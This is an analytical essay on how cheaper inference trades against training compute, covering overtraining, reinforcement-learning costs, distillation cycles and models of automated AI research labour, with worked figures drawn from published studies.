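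On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and notes that this fits the estimates of Villalobos and Atkinson, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, which is 1.16 OOMs. On a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, which compared models trained with one OOM less compute, each OOM of training compute replaced about one OOM of inference compute.

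Both figures come from comparing groups of models, not from letting a single model think for longer. Each band mixes models from different years, and a recent model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may use much better methods than an older one trained with 10²⁵. The true gap in effective compute would then be less than one OOM, and x would look lower than it is. Taking only the ten best scores probably increases this bias, because it favours the newest models in each cell.

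The token counts appear to be totals for the benchmark's 198 questions, or roughly 560 tokens per question for the larger models and 8,100 for the smaller ones. An answer of 560 tokens contains little reasoning, so the comparison is probably between large models that answer almost immediately and smaller ones trained to reason with reinforcement learning. If so, some of the effect attributed to the smaller models' extra tokens comes from their training.

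Counting tokens rather than FLOP causes an error in the opposite direction, because smaller models use less compute per token. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, as in standard recipes, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters and uses half an OOM less compute per token. A rate of 1.4 in tokens then becomes 0.9 in FLOP, and a rate of 1.16 becomes about 0.7.

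The 70% line is also well below current performance. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, and there are few public runs from which to calculate a rate at that level. Training compute is also an estimate for most closed models. So 1.4 is better read as "somewhat more than one" than as a measurement. Hex and the 2023 survey, which used quite different methods, give it some support.

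### What tenfold cheaper tokens are worth

If the price of a token falls tenfold, a developer who spends a fixed sum on each research task can put the whole gain into longer thinking. At an x of 1.4, the model then performs as if it had been trained with about five times as much compute. The figure is seven times at an x of 1.16 and three times at an x of 2. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency grows about tenfold a year, and at that rate a fivefold gain takes eight or nine months.

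A second tenfold fall in price would bring the total to 27 times, if the span were long enough. But the survey's typical span is one order of magnitude of training compute for each technique, which a 25-fold fall would use up.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that scores in every group levelled off beyond some number of tokens. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, while the slopes before the peak showed no consistent trend. This is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it looks, because each curve combines different models, and a decline at high token counts may only mean that some models that use many tokens perform poorly. The study also leaves out repeated sampling with selection, which had the longest span in the 2023 survey. Still, the pattern suggests that cheap tokens alone won't keep raising a given model's scores,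 and that developers have extended the useful range by releasing better models.

Task difficulty matters as much as price. OpenAI released two open models together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the larger one took nine times as much training compute. Both usually scored higher at higher reasoning effort. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points from each OOM of tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which simulates technical support, the smaller model gained more. Each slope comes from just two effort settings, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the larger model tended to have the advantage on the harder benchmarks. On tasks where a small model gains little from thinking, x is high and inference is a poor substitute for training.

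Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, controlled difficulty more finely. They tested five sizes of one family of reasoning models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on tasks such as adding a list of numbers. The chance of a correct sum fell roughly as e^(−n/ν), where n is the length of the list and ν measures the model's capability. The smallest model had a ν of 26, and the largest had a ν of 364. Larger models didn't use noticeably fewer tokens on the problems they solved.

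These results can be used to estimate roughly how many attempts the smallest model would need to match one attempt by the largest. The estimate assumes that a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, the attempts are independent, and the simple formula holds exactly. The last column accounts for the smaller model using less compute per token.

| Numbers to add | 1.5B model, one attempt | 70B model, one attempt | Attempts needed by 1.5B model | Inference compute compared with 70B model |
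|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 1,700 | 36 times |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | 50,000 | 1,100 times |

For lists of 50 numbers, the small model uses less compute than the larger one. Making the list six times longer increases the small model's relative compute use by more than three orders of magnitude. A fixed x that fits one benchmark reasonably well can therefore be badly wrong for the next harder one, and AI research includes many hard tasks. Premise 2 holds best for work that a model can already do some of the time.

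### Dividing compute between training and inference

A developer who can reach the same quality in several ways will want the cheapest. Let J be all the inference compute a model uses over its lifetime. Cutting J by 1% while keeping quality constant requires about 1/x per cent more training compute. At the cheapest combination the saving and the cost are equal, so T = xJ, and

training share = x / (1 + x)

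Epoch AI proves the rule and gives some examples. Suppose x is 1 and a developer spends 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) on training and 100 on inference. Increasing training compute tenfold and cutting inference compute tenfold would bring each to 10 zettaFLOP and reach the same quality with about a fifth of the total compute. If x is 2, the best way to divide 300 zettaFLOP is 200 for training and 100 for inference.

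The optimum stays close to an even split for any plausible rate x. Training should get 50% of the compute if x is 1, 58% if it is 1.4 and 67% if it is 2. One side should get more than ten times as much as the other only if x is above 10 or below 0.1. Like Epoch AI, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) simplifies by setting x to 1, which makes little difference here. The rule only needs x to hold near the developer's actual choice, but it fails once the developer can no longer trade one kind of compute for the other.

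As long as x stays constant, falling token prices don't change the best split of compute between training and inference. The developer keeps using the same fraction of compute for inference and gets more thinking from it.

Actual spending loosely fits the 58% figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60:40 split. The closeness is partly luck, because the $4.1 billion includes experiments as well as the training of released models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* covers other developers. If the finding in its title also holds for Anthropic, the company spent less on final training runs than on inference.

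Two Chinese developers were much further from an even split. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $38 million on inference. Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million, respectively, in the first half of the year. The rule assumes developers know in advance how much people will use their models, but a company still looking for customers may train for demand it doesn't yet have.

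### Why developers train small models for longer

The same trade-off affects model size. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that, for a fixed amount of training compute, the best results come from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model the team trained. It minimises the compute needed to train a model to a given quality, without counting the compute needed to run it. *Overtraining* means training a smaller model on more text per parameter than this ratio, which takes more training compute to reach the same quality but less compute to generate each token.

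Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put both costs into one sum:

total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (inference tokens)

where N is the number of parameters. They then looked for the cheapest combination of model size and training text at a given quality. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens. The cheapest choice is a model with 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, which lowers the total by 28%.

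In that example, training compute rises by 29% and inference compute per token falls by 55%. That saves 0.34 OOMs of inference compute for 0.11 OOMs of extra training compute, so x is about 3. Making the model slightly smaller than the Chinchilla ratio implies takes hardly any extra training compute, but further reductions take much more, which is why the 2023 survey's average over the full span is only 0.6.

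Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter to check whether small models keep learning as training data increases. Only the smallest model went past 1,000. The models improved throughout, but more slowly than a scaling law fitted to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters would predict.

Repeated sampling favors even smaller models trained on more text, because a smaller model can make more attempts within the same inference budget. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) jointly optimized model size, amount of training text and number of samples. With equal training and inference budgets, a model with 37 million parameters and 27 attempts solved 58% of a set of simple reasoning questions, while the best conventionally trained model, with 901 million parameters and one attempt, solved 18%. All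 the models were tiny, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where checking answers takes substantial resources.

Developers now train models on far more data per parameter than is Chinchilla-optimal. The smallest Llama 2 model, released in 2023, was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the ratio of model size to the Chinchilla-optimal size for the same training compute falls by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months. Small models are also well suited to generating synthetic training data because they take less compute to run.

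Overtraining makes runtime efficiency harder to measure. Someone who tracks the price of a fixed level of performance would see the cost of a token fall by a factor of 2.2 when the developer switches from 30 billion to 13.6 billion parameters. But the developer can make that switch with 29% more training compute and no new algorithm.

Model parameter counts have been falling to about 0.58 times their previous level each year, which cuts the compute needed per token by a factor of about 1.7. If runtime efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought assumed, overtraining could account for up to two fifths of that efficiency gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The real share is probably smaller, because at a fixed training budget a heavily overtrained model is somewhat less capable.

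Part of the historical fall in inference costs came from overtraining, which uses extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for inference. That part of the trend can't be relied on to continue in a software feedback loop on fixed chips. The extra training compute must come from the same stock that runs the automated researchers and their experiments, and each further step of overtraining saves less than the one before. A forecast double-counts some training compute if it attributes the whole fall in inference costs to software progress and then adds growth in training compute separately.

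## How cheaper inference lowers the cost of training

Overtraining uses extra training compute to make inference cheaper. Cheaper inference also reduces part of the cost of training the next model, because training a reasoning model now involves running it a great deal.

### What happens in a reinforcement learning step

A model doesn't write anything during *pre-training*, the long first stage of learning from text, but in RL it has to produce the attempts it learns from. One step of RL training goes as follows:

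1. The model writes several attempts at each task in a batch. This is inference.
2. A test, an answer key or another model scores each attempt. If the scorer is a model, this is inference too, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts it as a separate cost.
3. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The system copies the new parameters to the chips that write the attempts, and the next step begins.

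*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, partly on computers that volunteers contributed. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, or 4,096 attempts in all. The algorithm was a version of GRPO, which weights each attempt by comparing it with the others at the same task:

weight = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

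### How much of training is inference

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the earlier rule of thumb to RL: 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token and 6 to learn from it. If the algorithm learns from every token the model writes, generation is a quarter of the total. If it learns from only a fraction f of them, the share is

generation share = 2 / (2 + 6f)

which is 40% when f is a half and 77% when f is a tenth. Extra bookkeeping can push the share down. *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) also counts two further passes over each attempt, which compute how likely earlier versions of the model were to write it. With its settings, generation comes to only about 12% of the FLOP. INTELLECT-2 was at the other extreme, with about four times as much compute going to inference as to updates. It kept generating until it had a full batch of useful attempts and threw the others away.

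Generation accounts for a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. For every token, the chips load the parameters and the stored context from memory, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this loading, rather than arithmetic, as the main limit on speed. Developers pay for chips by the hour, so time is a better guide to cost than FLOP. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured generation at 49% of the time per step on ordinary tasks and 58% on tasks with long chains of thought. It also cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trained an agent to act in a simulated household, the figure was about 95%.

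Developers of large models rarely publish such numbers. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) is an exception. It describes an RL run for a 397-billion-parameter model that operates computers. The run used 512 chips for about five days, with half the chips generating attempts and half updating the model.

Suppose generation becomes ten times cheaper and nothing else changes. The table gives the new costs as a percentage of the old ones.

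| Generation's share of RL cost | New cost of RL | New cost of whole training run, if RL was a quarter of it | New cost of whole training run, if RL was half of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 89% | 78% |
| 70% | 37% | 84% | 69% |
| 90% | 19% | 80% | 60% |

So the saving on a whole run is well short of tenfold, because pre-training costs as much as before. RL's share of the run is uncertain. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for RL rose from about 20% to 28% of total compute as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. It may not keep rising, because in the mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pre-training always gets the largest share, and RL's share first grows with the budget and then shrinks. Instead of spending less, a developer could keep the RL budget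 fixed and run two to five times as many steps.

Some runtime savings don't carry over to training. A training step often has to wait for its slowest attempts, so lowering the average cost of an attempt may not shorten the step. The software that generates the attempts must also assign each token nearly the same probability as the training software does, and Gholipour and colleagues warn that differences in numerical precision can distort the update. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 report both a lower cost per attempt and a need for fewer attempts, so a published speed-up seldom translates directly into lower training costs for a model of the same quality.

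Developers also do a lot of inference outside the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs accounted for about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest includes spending on experiments and on generating synthetic data. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rest is inference.

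### Distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. To distil reasoning, a developer lets the teacher reason at length or make many attempts, keeps the outputs that pass a check, and trains the student on them. The student may be a smaller model that still reasons at length but costs less per token, or the same model as the teacher, trained to reach the answer in fewer tokens.

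In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose the developer has it make 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each of 100,000 problems. The attempts total 64 billion tokens and take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of the original training compute. Training on one condensed 1,000-token solution per problem then takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 200 times less than generating the attempts. Inference therefore accounts for almost all of the cost of this kind of training, so making tokens ten times cheaper makes it nearly ten times cheaper. If the newly trained model can solve similar problems in 1,000 tokens instead of 640,000, it saves as much compute as was spent on the attempts and training after about 100,000 new problems. The saving depends on the model doing as well on new problems as on the ones it trained on.

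In a newer variant, *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the attempts and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. According to the Qwen3 report, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it reached 74.4% on the AIME mathematics exam in 1,800 GPU-hours, whereas RL took 17,920. This comparison overstates the savings from distillation because it leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher.

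Developers can also distil from attempts saved during the teacher's own RL run. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) trained students this way in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, and building the dataset needed no further inference. Simply imitating the saved attempts worked worse than ordinary distillation, but students did about as well on average when they first imitated attempts at the easiest problems and then learned from pairs of good and bad attempts at harder ones. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) likewise treats the saved attempts as a second record of what the model learned, alongside its parameters.

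### Repeating the cycle

An improvement from longer thinking is temporary because the developer has to run the extra inference again on every task. Distillation makes some of the improvement permanent. If the improved model can also make good use of extra thinking, the developer can repeat the cycle from a higher starting point. This is called *iterated distillation and amplification*, where amplification means improving a model's performance with extra inference.

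AlphaGo Zero is the standard example, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes its training. The network started out random. Two copies of it, each using search, played 25,000 games against each other. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves that search had chosen and the winner of each game, which improved both its play without search and its later searches. They repeated this cycle roughly 1,160 times.

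Within 72 hours, the program could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days at 5,185 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about as good as a professional. The gap of more than 2,000 points means that the network alone would almost never beat the full program. Training had therefore made it possible to play at professional strength with little compute per move, but superhuman strength still required search during the game.

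Suppose that, for a language model, 25 times as much inference is worth ten times as much training compute, and that distillation keeps half of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. One cycle of extra inference and distillation would then improve the model as much as tripling its training compute, without using more inference per task. Four equally productive cycles would match a 100-fold increase in training compute. But if each cycle gained half as many orders of magnitude as the one before, the total would never exceed a factor of ten, however many cycles the developer ran. The speed of this route depends mostly on how quickly the gains shrink.

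Ordinary RL is a small version of the cycle. Making 16 attempts and favouring the best is a weak form of amplification, and the update distils the result into the model's parameters. AlphaGo Zero's search was a much stronger form of amplification, because it could look many moves ahead and Go's rules determine the winner.

### Ord's two scenarios

Ord's distinction between inference at deployment and inference during training is useful here because the two have opposite implications for the pace of progress.

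In the deployment scenario, base models improve slowly and new abilities come mainly from more thinking per task, which users pay for every time. The first human-level systems could cost more than the people they would replace. They would then bring in little profit for buying more chips, and the feedback from AI to AI progress would start slowly.

When extra inference is used in training, the developer pays for it once and every later copy of the model benefits. The simplest approach is to use a reasoning model to write or select better text for pre-training. Ord expects this mainly to let developers resume scaling up pre-training. Repeated amplification and distillation could bring faster progress, since each cycle may take much less time than a major pre-training run. Outsiders might also not notice this progress, because a developer can improve its internal models without releasing them.

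Ord became more cautious during 2025. The February paper, published by Forethought, stated that repeated distillation might lead to "explosive growth in capabilities". In the October report, Ord wrote only that it might bring "more rapid growth", and added that the lack of any visible success with language models should give readers pause. Ord also discussed Grok 4, for which xAI reportedly used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training, saw no great improvement in performance, and took this as inconclusive support for the deployment scenario. The February paper equated each order of magnitude of inference with 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. The October report replaced that figure with a range in which ten times the inference is worth three to ten times the pre-training, often with a plateau after a few orders of magnitude.

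### What limits the loop

RL extracts little information from each unit of compute. A right-or-wrong score on a 10,000-token attempt provides at most one bit, and only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds 1% of the time. Pre-training on the same amount of text gives the model something to learn from at every token.

With GRPO, the model learns nothing about a task from a group of attempts that all get the same score. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, 19% of groups of 16 contain only failures. At a success rate of 1% the figure is 85%, and at 0.1% it is 98%. The hardest tasks, from which the model could learn the most, therefore waste the most inference. In early tests for INTELLECT-2, a smaller model barely improved when trained on an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, but improved significantly after the researchers removed those that were too easy or too hard.

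Cheaper inference helps with this problem because a developer can afford more attempts at each hard task. But more attempts aren't always the best use of the money. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compared 5 attempts per problem with 64 and found similar final accuracy. Training with 5 attempts usually reached that accuracy with much less compute, especially on the harder problems.

A more specific threat to repeated cycles is that training can narrow the model's outputs. Amplification by repeated sampling relies on the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts, and RL reduced that range in several of the earlier comparisons with base models. If one cycle narrows the outputs, sampling in the next cycle will find fewer new solutions, unless the developer adds new tasks or stronger search methods.

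The cycle also needs a reliable way to score attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that where no test exists, DeepSeek has its model judge its own attempts against written criteria. Any errors in those judgments carry over into the training.

### Evidence from repeated rounds

INTELLECT-2 is a discouraging example of further RL on a model, QwQ-32B, that had already been through extensive RL. Two weeks of further training runs raised the model's score from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a programming benchmark, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Training was also less stable than with another model built on the same base, and the researchers suspected that the earlier RL was the cause. The project was small and had limited data, so a second round of RL may work better elsewhere.

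*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) is the best published evidence on the other side. DeepSeek ran RL several times, merged the resulting models' parameters, and started the next runs from the merged model. Scores on coding tasks kept rising over successive runs, and the models used their tokens more efficiently. DeepSeek is also training its model to construct new tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of errors. The company attributes essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more checkable sets of tasks rather than to better algorithms, so the results don't show how much repeating this process with a fixed set of tasks would improve a model.

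DeepSeek has documented several other parts of the cycle. For DeepSeek-V4, it used RL to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled more than ten of them into one model. For V4.1-Flash, it trained the model directly to reason less by subtracting a penalty for long reasoning from the reward, with a larger penalty at lower effort settings. Both methods differ somewhat from the process Ord describes, which would repeatedly use a long-thinking model to train its successor to do without the thinking.

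Evidence about the leading American developers is mostly indirect. Ord cites reports suggesting that OpenAI trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, which would be one turn of the cycle. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the preconditions for the cycle exist, including that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis' index has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, but can't observe the cycle itself in public data. Distillation between companies is better documented. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. One developer's spending on inference can therefore also lower a competitor's training costs.

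## More researchers, faster researchers or better researchers

When better software or distillation makes tokens cheaper, the developer still has to decide how to use the savings. Premise 5, that at least some of the savings should go into more thinking per researcher, depends on how much adding another copy helps compared with making existing copies faster or better.

### Number, speed and quality

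*Number* is how many researchers work at the same time. *Serial speed* is how much thinking one researcher does in an hour, which for an AI system depends on how quickly it generates tokens in a single chain. *Quality* is how much useful research a researcher produces from a given amount of thinking, including whether they can do the task at all.

A hypothetical project has 100 steps, each of which takes a researcher at normal speed one day. The project could go to a hundred average researchers, to one average researcher who works a hundred times as fast, or to one researcher who works at normal speed but has ideas the others never would.

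| Project | 100 average researchers | One researcher, 100 times as fast | One researcher with rare insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steps are independent | 1 day | 1 day | 100 days |
| Each step builds on the last | 100 days | 1 day | 100 days |
| Each step builds on the last, and one needs the rare insight | Never | Never | 100 days |

One researcher working a hundred times faster can always do the work of a hundred researchers by doing their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. If an average researcher had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a particular insight, a thousand working independently would have a 63% chance of reaching it at least once, as with repeated sampling, though someone would still have to recognise the good idea.

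A hundred people also differ in background, unlike a hundred copies of one model. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copies share the same biases, and that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein working with Bohr. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

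A larger thinking budget can raise the quality of each result, but it uses tokens that could have run other copies.

### Greenblatt's formula for research labour

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, combines number, speed and quality in a formula for how much research labour a developer gets from a fixed stock of compute:

research labour = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3 × (output per token)

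Each term is a ratio to the starting point. If tokens become ten times cheaper, for example, the cost reduction is 10.

The formula follows from an assumption about parallel work. Suppose N copies each work at speed s and produce q units of useful research per token. Doubling everyone's speed doubles the labour, while doubling the number of copies multiplies it by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, because of the parallelism penalty. So

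research labour = N^0.7 × s × q

The copies use N × s tokens a second, and on fixed chips that total can grow only as fast as tokens get cheaper. N is therefore proportional to the cost reduction divided by s, and substituting this into the equation gives Greenblatt's formula. The exponent on speed is only 0.3 because faster copies use tokens that could have supported more copies.

Making tokens ten times cheaper multiplies research labour by 5. Generating them ten times faster at the same price per token doubles it, and getting ten times the output from each token multiplies it by 10. Improving quality therefore helps most if all three are equally easy to improve, but improving it through longer thinking reduces the number of tasks that can be done. Giving each task ten times as many tokens leaves a tenth as many tasks, so each result has to become at least five times as valuable to make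 up for the loss.

Greenblatt borrowed the 0.7 from Davidson's takeoff model and didn't measure it on AI research. The formula also needs a link to the usual measure of software progress, training efficiency. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that runtime efficiency maps directly onto the size of an automated workforce, but that it is unclear how to convert training efficiency into a number of researchers. Greenblatt makes the conversion in three steps:

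1. Greenblatt guesses that doubling training efficiency is about as hard as cutting the inference cost of an existing capability by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.4.
2. A cheaper model is usually also faster, because it has fewer layers for each token to pass through. If a model's width grows in step with its depth, its parameters grow with the cube of the number of layers. Speed then rises with roughly the cube root of the cost reduction, so tenfold cheaper tokens also arrive about twice as fast.
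3. With output per token unchanged, the formula gives (cost reduction)^(0.7 + 0.3/3), or (cost reduction)^0.8. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, doubling training efficiency doubles research labour.

Greenblatt calls the exact match a coincidence and is unsure about the exponent of 1.25, considering anything from 0.5 to 2 plausible. Over that range, a tenfold gain in training efficiency produces between 2.5 and 40 times as much research labour. Greenblatt also expects a developer to do slightly better by putting some effort directly into speed and output per token, which would raise the final exponent from 1 to about 1.1.

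This calculation leaves out the possibility that better training makes researchers smarter. Davidson argued in reply that doubling training compute doubles a model's output per unit of compute once or twice, in addition to any reduction in the compute needed to run it. Greenblatt then raised the exponent to about 2, at which tenfold better algorithms bring a hundred times as much research labour, compared with ten times as much at an exponent of 1. Most of that difference comes from the value placed on quality, for which there is little evidence.

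### How many copies can work at once

Other estimates of the parallelism exponent vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4, but suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the most easily divided work first. The remaining work would be harder to do in parallel, so the exponent would fall as the population grew.

Greenblatt and Lifland include such a fall in a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They assume an exponent of 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers, and 0.3 when it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. The fivefold first expansion and the fiftyfold second one therefore each roughly triple research labour.

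The 200,000 researchers in the thought experiment are AI systems that each match the best human researchers and work 50 times as fast. Their number and speed alone would multiply research labour by about 160. Greenblatt's best guess is that progress would be only about 20 times as fast, presumably because the company has no more compute for experiments than its human counterpart.

Davidson has since come to favour an exponent of about 0.4. Greenblatt objects that 1,000 average researchers would then be worth only one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which seems far too low. But the same exponent makes 1,000 researchers worth 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which Greenblatt finds reasonable. The two may also mean different things by the exponent, since Davidson's figure could include the effect of scarce experiment compute. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else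 Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's model moves its forecast five years later under the "best guess" settings. A reply to that post puts the delay at two or three years under other settings.

If the exponent is constant and above zero, adding enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore proposes that effective research input is either the research effort available or the amount that current tools can divide up, coordinate and put back together, whichever is smaller.

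Better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of agents, raise this ceiling. It would probably jump once AI systems took over research, because new copies start with the same knowledge, don't need years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. But the ceiling would still be finite, and raising it further would take research. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the software feedback loop works as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly, the loop may accelerate more slowly or not at all.

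Nobody knows how many agents can usefully work on one problem at once. To find out, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed length of time. The experiment would show how large a group can get before additional agents start to duplicate one another's work, and how much that limit rises with better coordination tools.

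### Dividing tokens between tasks and thinking

An invented example shows how such a ceiling changes the best use of cheaper tokens. A developer has 30 million tokens for an afternoon of research. It runs N tasks at once and spends t tokens on each, so N × t is 30 million. The total output is

output = N^0.7 × q(t), where q(t) = t / (t + 70,000)

The function q gives the quality of each result. It is 0.3 at 30,000 tokens, 0.5 at 70,000 and 0.81 at 300,000, and it approaches 1 as thinking increases further.

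For a total budget of B tokens, N is B/t, and the output becomes B^0.7 × t^0.3 / (t + 70,000). This is greatest when

0.3/t = 1/(t + 70,000)

which gives t = 30,000. The budget has dropped out, so 30,000 tokens per task is best however many tokens the developer can afford. With 30 million tokens, it should run 1,000 tasks.

Now tokens become ten times cheaper, so the same money buys 300 million. The table compares several ways of spending them.

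| Tasks at once | Tokens per task | Quality of each result | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 4.5 times |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.30 | 5.0 times |
| 3,000 | 100,000 | 0.59 | 4.2 times |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 0.81 | 2.7 times |

The developer should put all the savings into more tasks. Longer thinking would improve every result, and running more tasks already has a parallelism penalty, but premise 5 still fails.

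The best thinking budget is longer when the parallelism exponent, λ, is lower. It equals 70,000 × (1 − λ)/λ tokens, or about 57,000 tokens when λ is 0.55 and 105,000 when λ is 0.4. This budget doesn't depend on the price of a token, so once the developer has reached it, it should spend any further savings on more copies.

The answer changes if only 1,000 tasks can usefully run at once and all of them are already running. The savings then have to go into thinking, which rises to 300,000 tokens per task, and output rises 2.7 times. Premise 5 holds, but cheaper tokens bring a smaller gain than they would without the limit. A second tenfold fall in price would add only about 20% to output, because quality can't exceed 1.

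The limit could also be gradual. Suppose the exponent falls from 0.7 to 0.3 beyond 1,000 tasks, as it does for large workforces in Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment. The developer should then spend all the savings from the first 5.4-fold fall in price on thinking, which raises the budget to about 163,000 tokens per task, and spend any further savings on more tasks. After the full tenfold fall, the developer runs about 1,800 tasks, and output is 2.8 times what it was.

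All of this assumes that quality levels off as thinking grows. If each doubling of the thinking budget multiplied the value of a result by more than 2^0.7, or about 1.6, the developer should put all its compute into thinking, even with no limit on the number of tasks. Benchmark scores don't show whether this happens. A model that gains ten points from each tenfold increase in tokens improves by a smaller percentage each time, but the last few points may matter far more for research than the first.

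### Work that needs a minimum quality

On some tasks, a result below a minimum quality is worth nothing. If results in the example are useful only at a quality of 0.6 or above, each task needs at least 105,000 tokens. Ten thousand tasks with 30,000 tokens each would produce nothing useful, while 285 tasks with 105,000 tokens each would all produce useful results and use a tenth as many tokens in total.

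The standard model of research leaves out such cases because it adds up all research effort on a single scale. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the model has an odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, capability gains add more to research than a headcount implies.

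Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into tasks, with AI systems doing some and human researchers doing the rest. Extra work on one task is a poor substitute for missing work on another. Using Tadepalli's central value for this substitutability, AI systems that could do half of the tasks would raise research output to at most 5.9 times what the human staff could manage alone, however many copies the developer ran. If AI systems could do 90% of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370 times. The maximum rises as AI systems become able to do more tasks, but running more copies only brings output closer to it.

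Within a single task, however, Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so doing a task outstandingly well is equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. Longer thinking therefore counts as efficiency if it improves work an AI system can already do, and as capability only if it lets the system do a new task.

In the example, a minimum standard makes longer thinking worthwhile only until each task meets it. After that, the developer should again spend its savings on more tasks. Cheaper inference keeps improving quality only if there are harder problems that become affordable as the price falls. It doesn't help with problems that the model can't solve however long it thinks, which require better training.

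A developer could also vary the budget by task, running many AI researchers with small token budgets on routine work and reserving a large share of the tokens for a few hard problems. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that, if extra inference raises ability enough, a company with huge numbers of AI researchers at the level of the best humans might also be able to run a smaller number that are substantially better than any human.

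### An expensive first researcher

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate around 10 trillion tokens a day. On an AI research benchmark, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a day of expert work takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a factor of ten in either direction. They also assume that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, but the first ones may cost more.

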